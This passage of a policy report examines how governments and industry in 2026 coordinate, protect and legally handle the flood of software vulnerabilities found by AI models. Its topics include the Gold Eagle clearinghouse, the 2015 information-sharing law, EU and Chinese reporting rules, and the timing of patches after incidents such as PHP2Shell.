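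A month later CISA replaced the older system with VINCE-NT. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that the new system went live on 17 September and that CISA hosts and manages it without Carnegie Mellon. The agency promised better triage, more automated publishing and clearer records of which suppliers' products a flaw affects. The CERT Coordination Center still accepts reports, but since 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use VINCE-NT.

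Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) adds that the new system gives CISA's disclosure team better case metrics. Neither report mentions Gold Eagle, so it isn't clear from them whether the bulk sorting now feeds VINCE-NT.

### The experts' doubts and the government's replies

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists what Gold Eagle could achieve. Moussouris thought a service that checked and matched reports before maintainers saw them would be valuable. But she thought it could prevent overlapping scans only among its own participants, since other researchers would keep scanning whatever they liked. She thought the government would do better to start by coordinating its own agencies' scans.

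Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting to vendors and maintainers first. He thought Gold Eagle would be more useful for telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. He also called the worry about validation "a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Moussouris argues in her own post that validation is still largely human work. The OSS Scanner test gives Lorenc's view some support, at least for findings that a good model rates as serious.

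Staffing was a more immediate concern. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute replied that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and prioritise reports before passing them to the centre. That would reduce the number of reports an analyst has to read, but the centre would have no more analysts to handle difficult cases, such as a flaw that ten suppliers must fix on the same day.

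Critics also questioned the choice of Treasury to lead. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which may explain the choice. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and maintainers have trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and already work with CISA, but have no such relationship with Treasury. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead, because Congress gave that agency the job and the administration then cut it back. CISA replied in its 14 August fact sheet that it helps run Gold Eagle and that the clearinghouse supplements private efforts without replacing them. CISA did not address the complaint about money. The September move gave CISA direct control of the clearinghouse's casework, which partly meets the objection to Treasury but also makes the speed of that work depend on an agency that Stamos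 says has been hollowed out.

These critics have commercial interests. Stamos and Lorenc work for companies that sell software security, Lorenc's company also runs a coordination effort that overlaps with Gold Eagle, and Moussouris sells advice on disclosure. But they disagree with one another enough that these interests don't explain their doubts very well.

In *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), academics at the Internet Governance Project objected on principle to a state-run clearinghouse, before Gold Eagle was named. They argue that it invites groupthink and lets the state see into developers' proprietary models. They prefer decentralised disclosure under widely accepted norms, and cite Project Glasswing as a successful example. Glasswing is good evidence that private programmes can find many flaws, but weaker evidence that they can coordinate, because Anthropic's autumn corrections removed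 many duplicates from its own findings before anyone had compared them with OpenAI's or Google's.

Even a clearinghouse that works perfectly may leave flaws unpatched. Practitioners quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* said that coordination doesn't create more engineers or maintenance windows, the periods when a hospital, for example, can switch off a machine to update it. A former CISA official argues in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared information could still help local governments that cannot find flaws themselves. Another former official doubts that companies will report unpatched flaws without clearer legal protection.

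Moussouris wanted Treasury to record a baseline before the programme grew, including how many flaws get repaired, how long repairs take and how often the flaws return. Without one, a count of processed reports would not show whether repairs had improved, because Gold Eagle could match and rank 10,000 findings while maintainers still patched about three a day.

### Private coordination bodies

Moussouris counted three new private efforts that appeared in the month before her post. In her summary, the Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena orchestrates findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, sells the fix. Gold Eagle partly overlaps with each of them. Alpha-Omega, an older Linux Foundation project, mainly gives out money.

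**Athena** is a coalition whose work is the closest to Gold Eagle's sorting. Someone has to see findings to organise them, so a maintainer would want to know which members see the details before there is a patch. The member that found the flaw already has them, but one that only ships the library may need just a warning, unless it has to test a repair and so needs the working exploit. Lorenc said he hoped that the private efforts would work with Gold Eagle and with each other, and imagined "some flowchart about who you tell in what order", so by his account the order was still unsettled in August.

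If Moussouris describes **Lightwell** correctly, customers fund it by paying for repairs. IBM's and Red Hat's engineers presumably see a flaw before the patch exists, since they have to write it. Paying engineers to fix flaws helps with the shortage that a clearinghouse does not address. But customers pay for repairs to software they use, so money will go to a compression library inside a bank's servers sooner than to an obscure program that runs pumps for a few small waterworks.

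Projects apply to **Alpha-Omega** for grants rather than joining it as a company joins a coalition. Microsoft and Google started it in 2022 with $5 million, and Amazon joined later. In April 2026, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security, part of which went to Alpha-Omega and its parent organisation. "Alpha" was meant to help the most critical projects directly, often by paying for security staff, and "Omega" was meant to scan at least 10,000 others automatically. When a grant pays for an engineer inside a project, unpatched findings can stay with the people who fix them. The two volunteers would probably benefit more from such an engineer than from a better-sorted queue.

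Outsiders should treat any total these bodies publish as the body's own claim until they can trace it to maintainers' patches. They can do what Garrity did with Anthropic and look for the published advisory behind each claimed fix. Even accurate patch counts would overstate the combined effect when added together if Athena, Lightwell and Gold Eagle each took credit for the same patch.

### One large target or several small ones

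A clearinghouse holds details of many unfixed flaws, and an attacker who broke in would get them all at once. Moussouris calls this a "bug jackpot". The number of flaws it holds depends on how many findings arrive each day and how long each one stays. Anthropic alone reported about 21 findings a day to maintainers between May and November. If a clearinghouse received that many and kept each for 90 days, it would hold about 1,900 at any time.

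Using several stores doesn't necessarily help. Suppose there are 1,000 unpatched flaws, and any store has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one break-in | Flaws taken in each break-in | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store with all 1,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Ten stores with 100 each | 18% | 100 | 20 |
| Ten stores with all 1,000 each | 18% | 1,000 | 183 |

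Dividing the findings among ten stores exposes as many flaws on average as keeping them in one, though in smaller batches. Keeping the same findings in all ten exposes about nine times as many, and it brings back the duplication that clearinghouses are supposed to remove. The real arrangement is somewhere between the two, because the finder, Athena, CISA and every supplier may all hold the same finding about the image library at once.

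The model understates the risk to a central store, which would attract more skilled attackers than a small one. The operator of a large store can afford better protection but may still be careless. Moussouris points out that access keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public GitHub repository for six months. Her post doesn't connect those keys to vulnerability reports, but CISA now hosts VINCE-NT.

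### Holding less, and what that costs

A clearinghouse could store hashes of findings instead of their details. The hashes on Anthropic's ledger would not work for matching, because differently worded descriptions of the same bug produce different hashes. Participants would have to agree on a format for a short fingerprint, such as the project, the function and the type of bug, and hash that. Two companies that found the same flaw would then submit the same hash, and the clearinghouse could put them in touch without learning where the flaw was.

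Fingerprints short enough to match can also be guessed. With 10,000 projects, 1,000 functions in each and 50 types of bug, there are 500 million possible fingerprints. A computer that tries a million a second would get through them in less than nine minutes. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from guessing, but somebody must then protect the key. A clearinghouse that holds only hashes also cannot validate or rank a flaw, so it could do little beyond matching.

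Splitting custody keeps the details available. The clearinghouse can encrypt each record and divide the key among three organisations so that any two can open it together. With the same 2% annual chance of a break-in at each, the chance that an attacker gets into at least two is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

That is about a seventeenth of the risk with a single holder. The benefit shrinks if all three use the same cloud provider, or if a single employee has access to two of them. Two organisations must also respond before anyone can work on an urgent flaw. Once they open the record, the full record is on an analyst's computer. The clearinghouse therefore still needs the precautions Moussouris recommends for any such system: checking every access request, limiting each person's access and planning for a breach.

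Deleting a flaw's details after maintainers patch it would reduce the damage from a later break-in, particularly for hospitals that have not installed the patch. But the store would still hold the unpatched flaws that make it attractive to attackers. Maintainers had patched only about an eighth of Anthropic's reported findings by November, so most of the records would have remained. Deletion also makes it harder to recognise an old flaw when somebody reports it again, or to investigate why a repair took so long.

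CISA planned to move active cases to VINCE-NT and leave inactive ones in the original VINCE "for the foreseeable future". Some inactive cases may involve unrepaired flaws, because a supplier may have stopped answering, so an attacker has two systems to try. For flaws with a published fix, a compromise would be to keep the public advisory for matching and delete the working exploit. The maintainers could keep their own copy, which they need to check that later versions don't reintroduce the bug.

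## What governments and regulators may do with the findings they receive

In April 2026 the US government encouraged large banks to use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own systems for flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five systemically important banks on 7 April, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Within days, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and three others were testing the model internally, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tells Banks to Use Anthropic to Spot Vulnerabilities*, which cites Bloomberg.

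Suppose one of these banks finds a serious flaw in a supplier's payment software that would let an outsider who can reach the server read other people's transactions. Hundreds of smaller banks run the same software, though nobody seems to have exploited the flaw. The bank will tell the supplier, who can fix it. Officials could warn the smaller banks in the meantime, but no general US rule requires the bank to tell officials about a flaw that nobody has exploited.

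The bank's lawyers would see several risks in telling them:

- A supervisor could treat the flaw as evidence of poor security and penalise the bank.
- Customers could use the report in a lawsuit after a break-in, or the supplier could sue the bank for inspecting its code.
- A journalist or a competitor could ask for the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US public-records law.
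- A thief could steal the report from a government computer.
- An intelligence agency could use the flaw against foreign targets and prefer that nobody repair it.

The chance of a penalty depends partly on who is in power. US bank regulators recently raised the threshold for criticising a bank, and Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants them to reverse the change because of AI cyber risks. Banks may also take a risk by not reporting what they find. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, says regulators may eventually take an interest in whether banks participate in the voluntary clearinghouse, or at least consider its information.

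### What the 2015 Act protects

As written, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses most of these worries. (It is often called CISA 2015 but is unrelated to the agency CISA, which Congress created three years later.) The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and with each other. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) summarizes indicators as information that describes or identifies security vulnerabilities, or the tools and procedures attackers may use. Defensive measures include patches and workarounds.

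The Act counts a security vulnerability as an indicator even if nobody has exploited it, so the bank doesn't have to wait for an attack. It defines a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help somebody defeat a security control. But an indicator includes only the information necessary to describe or identify the problem. That easily covers the version number, the faulty function and the steps to reproduce the flaw, but probably not a complete scan of the bank's network with a map of its servers and the names of its customers.

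If a report qualifies and the bank follows the Act's procedures, it gets five main protections:

| Protection | What it does for the bank | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Blocks lawsuits over the act of sharing | Customers can still sue over a break-in or weak security |
| Antitrust | Lets competing banks exchange findings | The banks cannot agree to boycott the supplier |
| Public records | Exempts the shared information from FOIA | Agencies can still pass it to each other |
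| Regulatory use | Bars governments from using it to regulate or punish lawful activities | Officials can use it when they write cybersecurity rules |
| Legal privilege | Preserves the confidentiality of the bank's dealings with its lawyers | An ordinary scan report does not become privileged |

The limit on regulatory use matters most to the bank, but it has two weaknesses. It protects "lawful activities", so it is least reliable for a bank that fears it has already broken a security rule. It also restricts only what officials do with the shared report, so an examiner who finds the same flaw in the bank's own maintenance log could still criticise the bank for it.

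The protections also depend on how the bank prepares and sends the report. It must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. If it sends the report electronically, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's official process to get the liability protection, although the Act makes an exception for a company talking to its own federal regulator about a threat. Emailing a contact at the Pentagon would not qualify. K&L Gates warned in July that companies should not assume a submission to Gold Eagle meets these conditions, particularly if it goes through a platform run by a university. CISA has since taken over the platform for disclosure cases, which reduces the concern about a university-run platform, but it is still unclear whether Gold Eagle's bulk intake counts as the official process.

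A bank that reports through the official process is protected from several uses of its report, but it can't choose who sees it, which is a drawback if it wants few people to know. Under the Act, Homeland Security passes these reports to a fixed group of federal bodies. The Treasury audit lists these bodies as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, plus the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

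The older Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which Congress created in 2002 with no expiry date, offers some of the same protections. If CISA validates a submission about critical infrastructure, the information is exempt from FOIA, and regulators cannot use it against the company that submitted it. The law also restricts direct use of the submission in civil lawsuits, but it doesn't offer the antitrust protection that two banks would want before comparing findings.

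Neither law protects the act of finding the flaw. If the supplier says the bank broke its licence or hacked its product, the bank can point to a 2022 Justice Department policy that directs federal prosecutors to decline charges over good-faith security research. K&L Gates notes that any administration can change that policy, and that it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a supplier from suing.

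### What happened after 30 September

The 2015 Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. The Act lapsed, and Congress revived it through short extensions, between which it briefly lapsed again. The last extension was due to end on 30 September 2026. In July a senior White House official said that the Act made Gold Eagle possible. "Without that reauthorization, this effort is fundamentally challenged," the official told reporters, according to The Record.

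Congress extended the Act again, to 11 December 2026, as part of a stopgap funding package. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the package at the start of September. The extension kept Gold Eagle's legal basis in place for another ten weeks.

The House of Representatives included a ten-year extension of the cyber information-sharing law in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version leaves it out. *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (MeriTalk) reports that the House provision would also add a definition of AI and update the sharing procedures. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked for the extension on 1 November and that the administration's top cyber officials also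 want one.

The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee. He says he will support a long renewal if an amendment bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with CISA, the agency whose earlier work on online misinformation angered him.

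In early December the two bills that could include a renewal of the Act were both in trouble. The Act and government funding were both due to expire on 11 December, and Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported fears that the defence bill might fail for the first time in decades, partly because of a dispute over the war with Iran. Congress was expected to pass another stopgap funding bill lasting into early 2027, and earlier stopgaps had also extended the Act. Republicans lose control of the Senate in January, so Paul will no longer chair the committee. Peters is retiring, but the next most senior Democrat on the committee has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

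If Congress let the Act expire, reports the bank had already sent would stay protected, because the Act keeps its protections for information shared while it was in force. A report sent on 10 December would remain exempt from FOIA, but one sent on 14 December could be withheld only under the 2002 scheme or FOIA's ordinary exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. The bank's lawyers therefore have a reason to send reports early, or to send none until Congress acts.

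The damage a lapse would do to Gold Eagle is less certain than the official's warning suggests. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the year of short extensions. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. Companies that already trust each other can rely on existing contracts and habits, but a new clearinghouse has to recruit people who have neither. "Fundamentally challenged" may therefore be a fair description of Gold Eagle, even if it exaggerates the effect on the industry as a whole.

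### Treasury's promise to the banks

Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money, and that warnings about this helped draw Treasury Secretary Bessent into AI policy. To encourage banks to scan their systems, Treasury reportedly promised that the results would stay private, including from regulators. By July that promise was in tension with Gold Eagle, which Treasury also runs and which is supposed to share findings across government.

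The two commitments are compatible if Treasury treats a flaw in a product differently from a bank's exposure to it. Other agencies need to know that version 4 of the payment software lets strangers read transactions, but not which bank found this, how many of its servers run version 4, or how long the bank took to notice. Treasury could keep the scan to itself and share only a description of the flaw. This works well for widely used software but badly for a system that only two banks have, because anyone who reads the report can guess where it came from.

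A promise from Bessent has limited force, even if it is sincere. Of the three main federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) are outside Treasury, so he cannot make commitments for them. The third, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), is a bureau within Treasury, which may worry some banks. Gold Eagle launched without published confidentiality rules, so a bank would be relying on the 2015 Act's limit on regulatory use and on the discretion of the next Treasury secretary.

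Treasury's record offers some reassurance. Its inspector general found that the department shared indicators adequately in 2023 and 2024, and that the 122 documents the auditors reviewed, about five a month, contained no personal information. The audit also notes that the Act didn't require Treasury to follow the government's joint sharing procedures, so its two offices wrote their own rules to match. Officials followed those rules carefully, but the volume was far smaller than Gold Eagle's bulk intake.

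The regulators have made their own promise, about leaks rather than penalties. In 2025 the OCC discovered that an intruder had used a compromised account to read its email, including sensitive material about the banks it supervises. Trade groups responded in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025) by asking the regulators to meet the standards they impose on banks, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and collecting less data.

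On 16 July 2026, two days after Gold Eagle's launch, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC announced new procedures for "highly sensitive information". A bank flags the material at the start of an examination, and examiners may then read it on the bank's premises or systems instead of taking copies, or accept a summary. In *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), the regulators also commit to telling a bank about a material breach of its confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovery, unless legal restrictions apply. Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Coordinated Approach To Protect Highly Sensitive Information* explains that the 72 hours start only once the agency has a reasonable basis to think a breach has occurred and knows whose information is affected.

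The examiners can still see everything. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* points out that a bank cannot withhold what they ask for, and that they can decide to keep a copy after all. A bank also cannot enforce the arrangement. Julie Andersen Hill, a law school dean, says in American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks’ data-security asks* that banks "will not be able to sue". So an examiner who asks for the bank's security test results will probably learn about the payment flaw, whatever Treasury promised about the scan.

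### When an intelligence agency wants the flaw

The US government both repairs flaws and exploits them. When an agency learns of one that the supplier doesn't know about, it is supposed to use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide between the two. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. In outline:

1. The agency tells a secretariat at the NSA about a flaw that is "newly discovered and not publicly known", and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it.
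2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a board with members from about ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA all have seats.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the supplier within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, it reviews that decision every year.

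The board weighs how many people use the product, how much harm an attack could do and how much intelligence the flaw would yield. It also considers how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw, and AI has changed that factor the most. When others find the same flaws more often, keeping a flaw in popular software secret puts the Americans who run it at greater risk, which is a reason to disclose more. But a model that finds flaws in bulk also gives an intelligence agency many more to choose from, which creates a temptation to disclose less.

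It is hard to tell whether the board favors disclosing flaws or keeping them. The government's first public figures, released in 2025, show that it disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but not how many it kept. Anthropic alone has been reporting more than 39 flaws to maintainers every two days, so a board like this one would have to work very differently to handle even a small share of Gold Eagle's intake.

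The process can cover flaws that companies submit, although the drafters had in mind flaws that agencies find, buy or come across in their own operations. The charter's test is whether a flaw is publicly known, not who found it, and it treats a flaw as publicly known once the supplier is aware of it. If our bank tells only the government, its finding could therefore go to the board, but if it tells the supplier first, the finding falls outside the process.

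Telling the supplier first doesn't fully protect the bank, because the equities process does not stop an agency from using a flaw while customers are still installing the patch. The 2015 Act is the better safeguard here. It allows federal agencies to use what companies share only for listed purposes, including protecting computer systems, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes, but not breaking into a foreign ministry. But a violation would be classified, so the bank would have almost no chance of discovering it.

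There is also a practical argument that agencies would not misuse such reports. The NSA has other ways to find flaws, now including Mythos, and a single leak about the misuse of a bank's report would scare other companies away from Gold Eagle. However, a bank has no way to enforce this restraint.

### Duties to report in Europe and China

American reporting duties begin with an attack. Banks must already notify their main regulator within 36 hours of a serious incident. The broader Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in many industries to report incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* says the law could apply to about 316,000 organisations. It takes effect only when CISA publishes its final rules, and CISA missed a legal deadline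 in October 2025 and a later target in May 2026. The payment flaw triggers neither duty while nobody has exploited it.

The European Union and China both impose duties on the supplier, with very different triggers:

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 vulnerability rules |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | Since 1 September 2021 |
| Who must report | Manufacturers of digital products | Suppliers of network products |
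| Trigger | An attacker is exploiting a flaw, or a severe incident affects the product's security | The supplier learns of a flaw |
| First deadline | 24 hours | Two days |
| Recipient | A national cyber response team and ENISA | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

Under the European law, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. A flaw counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A test exploit that Mythos builds on the bank's own server doesn't count, so a manufacturer can receive thousands of AI findings without having to report any of them.

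That trigger was a compromise. While legislators were negotiating the law in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a 24-hour reporting rule would give many governments a running list of unpatched flaws. They wanted an explicit ban on using the reports for espionage or attacks. Under the final law, the national team that receives a report can delay sharing it with its counterparts in other member states if there are good security reasons. Manufacturers must still tell officials about flaws that may have no patch, but by then at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, so keeping it secret offers less protection.

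China's rules give the state much earlier notice, because the two-day deadline applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw or written a patch. People who find flaws generally may not publish the details before the supplier has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company did not promptly tell it about the Log4j flaw, which one of the company's engineers had found and reported to the American foundation that maintains the software.

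Western governments suspect that Chinese intelligence benefits from these reports. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso wrote for the Atlantic Council in 2023 that the ministry shares its database with a national response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Their work shows that the agency has a route to the flaws, but proving that a particular attack began with a compulsory report is much harder, because the attacker could have found the same flaw independently. The United States has a comparable route, because the Act's recipients include the Defense Department and the intelligence director. The important differences are that American companies can choose not to report, and that the Act limits what officials may do with the reports it covers.

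### What the bank should do

In the United States, the bank's safest course is to tell the supplier first, which takes the flaw outside the equities process. While the 2015 Act is in force, the bank should then send the government a short report through the official channel, describing the software but leaving out the bank's own network. It can also ask CISA to protect the report under the 2002 scheme. This approach gives smaller banks a chance of an early warning and gives a supervisor little to use. If the Act has lapsed, the bank can reasonably wait a few weeks for Congress to act, unless it sees signs of an attack. The danger to other banks would then outweigh most of the legal risk.

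If the flaw is in code that only this bank runs, there is much less reason to tell anyone. The bank can repair it, and knowing about it would not make any other institution safer.

A bank in Frankfurt can also choose whether to report the flaw, because the European law puts the duty to report on the supplier, and only once an attack has begun. Reporting voluntarily creates no new obligations for the bank under that law. If an attacker gets in and the incident is major, separate EU rules for the financial sector require the bank itself to notify its supervisor within 24 hours of discovering it.

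A bank in Shanghai that reports a flaw to its supplier is effectively reporting it to the state, because the supplier must pass the report on within two days. After the Alibaba case, the bank would be wise to inform the ministry directly when it tells the supplier. The bank could not warn a bank in New York that runs the same software.

The Chinese rule can also affect the American bank. If the bank's supplier also sells the payment software in China, it may have to report the flaw to the Chinese ministry within two days of hearing from the bank. If the bank hasn't told the U.S. government because it wants to avoid a leak, the Chinese government could be the only one that knows about the flaw.

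## How fast decisions are made and how fast they need to be

European and Chinese law give suppliers a day or two to report certain flaws. Most decisions about restricted AI models have no such deadline, and in 2026 they usually took weeks:

| Decision | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser confidentiality terms for Glasswing partners | Launch, 7 April | Press report, 18 May | 41 |
| First large expansion of Glasswing | Launch, 7 April | 2 June | 56 |
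| Partial authorisation of Mythos 5 | Export directive, 12 June | 26 June | 14 |
| End of the export controls | Export directive, 12 June | 30 June | 18 |
| Launch of Gold Eagle | Executive order, 2 June | 14 July | 42 (30 ordered) |
| Approval of GPT-5.6's general release | Limited preview, 26 June | Press report, 8 July | 12 |
| ENISA's access to a Mythos model | Offer confirmed, 1 June | 10 September | 101 |

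Some of this time was probably useful, since Anthropic could learn from its first 50 partners before adding 150 more. The first figure is slightly too high, because partners heard about the new terms a few days before the press did.

Granting access took much longer than restricting it. The Commerce Department could impose the export controls immediately and on its own, but reopening access and admitting ENISA both required negotiations with Anthropic.

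### How quickly attacks and repairs happen

Attackers often start before a patch exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates, from investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation came an average of a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can greatly lower the mean, so it doesn't show how soon a typical attack follows a patch.

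Attacks on a famous flaw can begin within minutes of its announcement. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, fixed two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Either could let an outsider take over a web server without logging in. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit them within 45 minutes of the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

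Attackers exploit few published flaws. CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) reports that the industry had published about 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and that VulnCheck knew of real attacks using 1,363 of them. That is about 1.4%, though some attacks go unnoticed.

Repairs take longer. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, but that counts only the bugs that maintainers had fixed by May. Users then have to install the patch. Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches, as summarised by CPO Magazine, found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch, up from 32 a year earlier, and patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use. The study's data end in October 2025, before any of the restricted models in this report existed.

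How quickly a fix is installed depends heavily on who installs it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites after the October fix. On selected networks where a hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96% of sites showed a fixed version within two days. On cloud servers that owners update themselves, only 13% did within two days, and 23% after two weeks. Some servers install a fix without changing the version number they display, so the true shares are higher, but IPinfo found that this couldn't explain most of the gap.

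Even careful owners can be slow to patch, because they first have to find every copy of the software, then check that the update doesn't break anything that depends on it, as security executives explain in IT Brew's *PHP raises questions on how (and when) to patch*. Experts and US officials told CNA that rushed patching was likely a major factor in a series of outages in November, though the causes were still unclear.

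### Which clock matters for which decision

An organisation that applies to join a programme usually has months to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, the 56 days before Glasswing's expansion took up between a quarter and a half of the time new members would have had. A few more days of checking would have mattered much less. However, an organisation that applies during an attack needs an answer within hours.

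Warnings to outsiders have to keep up with exploitation. If a serious flaw had been found on Glasswing's launch day, maintainers working at Anthropic's average speed would have patched it by 21 April, nearly four weeks before partners had general permission to discuss their findings. Attackers can study a patch as soon as it is public. A late warning can still help the many organisations that haven't installed the patch, but each day of delay gives attackers more time to reach them first.

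The general release of a model is different because waiting can protect people. If a trusted partner finds a flaw on its first day with a new model, the patch takes about 14 days and a typical organisation needs another 43 to install it, so it takes about 57 days before users are reasonably safe from people who find the same flaw with the public version. OpenAI had approval for GPT-5.6's general release after 12 days of limited preview, before the average patch would have been ready.

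The 57-day figure is a rough guide, because it combines a mean and a median from different sets of flaws and because safeguards on the public version can block some attackers. But the calculation suggests that officials who speed up every decision equally will sometimes make defenders less safe.

### What happened with PHP2Shell and Log4j

PHP2Shell shows how an emergency response works when the people involved have had time to prepare. The security companies Calif and Wiz found the flaws in August. OpenAI helped coordinate a private response over the next two months, and says it also brought in CISA and the White House, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Then the secret leaked. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, by a company that filters web traffic, gives this timeline in UTC:

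- **20 October, about 15:00:** The flaws' CVE numbers start to circulate online, without technical details.
- **19:30:** PHP's developers announce the coming fix and move it forward a day, to 14:00 on 21 October.
- **About 20:00:** Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working. It deletes the video, but copies circulate.
- **21 October, 03:59:** Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws.
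- **07:41:** Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix.
- **14:00:** PHP releases the fix to everyone.

The developers took about four and a half hours to change the plan and published the fix within a day of the leak. They could do this because the fix was nearly ready and Linux distributors already had copies. Earlier work on the problem had been much slower. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation found one of the two flaws in 2024 but couldn't agree on a fix.

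CISA and the National Security Agency urged organisations to patch on the day of the release. Under a standing CISA directive, federal civilian agencies must repair by a set date any flaw that CISA adds to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA added the PHP flaws on 26 October and set a deadline of 29 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*.

The standing rule could have applied sooner. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA counts attempted attacks as exploitation, even if they fail. Several security companies had seen attempts by 21 October, but CISA said that day that it had observed none. It wouldn't say what evidence it used five days later. Even when a rule sets the deadline in advance, somebody has to decide when its condition is met.

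The Log4j emergency of 2021 allows a more direct comparison, because CISA used both a standing rule and a special order. Details of the flaw became public on 9 December. The next day, CISA added it to the list under a standing directive that was five weeks old, and gave agencies until 24 December. CISA issued an emergency directive for Log4j a week later, on 17 December. It moved the deadline up by only one day, to 23 December, but added useful instructions for products that had no patch yet.

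In both cases, standing arrangements sped up the order. They did less to speed up installation. IT Brew reports that some federal agencies were slow to apply the PHP patch. The hosting companies' quick updates suggest that already having someone responsible for installing patches when an emergency starts helps more.

### Faster decisions and the mistakes they invite

Published criteria save time because applicants know which documents to send, and those who cannot qualify don't apply. But dishonest applicants also learn what to fake. A patient criminal group could register a company and wait the year that Anthropic requires of small testing firms. Strict criteria also exclude unusual applicants who would be safe, such as a skilled researcher without a company. Anthropic can refuse firms that meet its criteria, which helps keep out dishonest applicants but brings back some of the delay.

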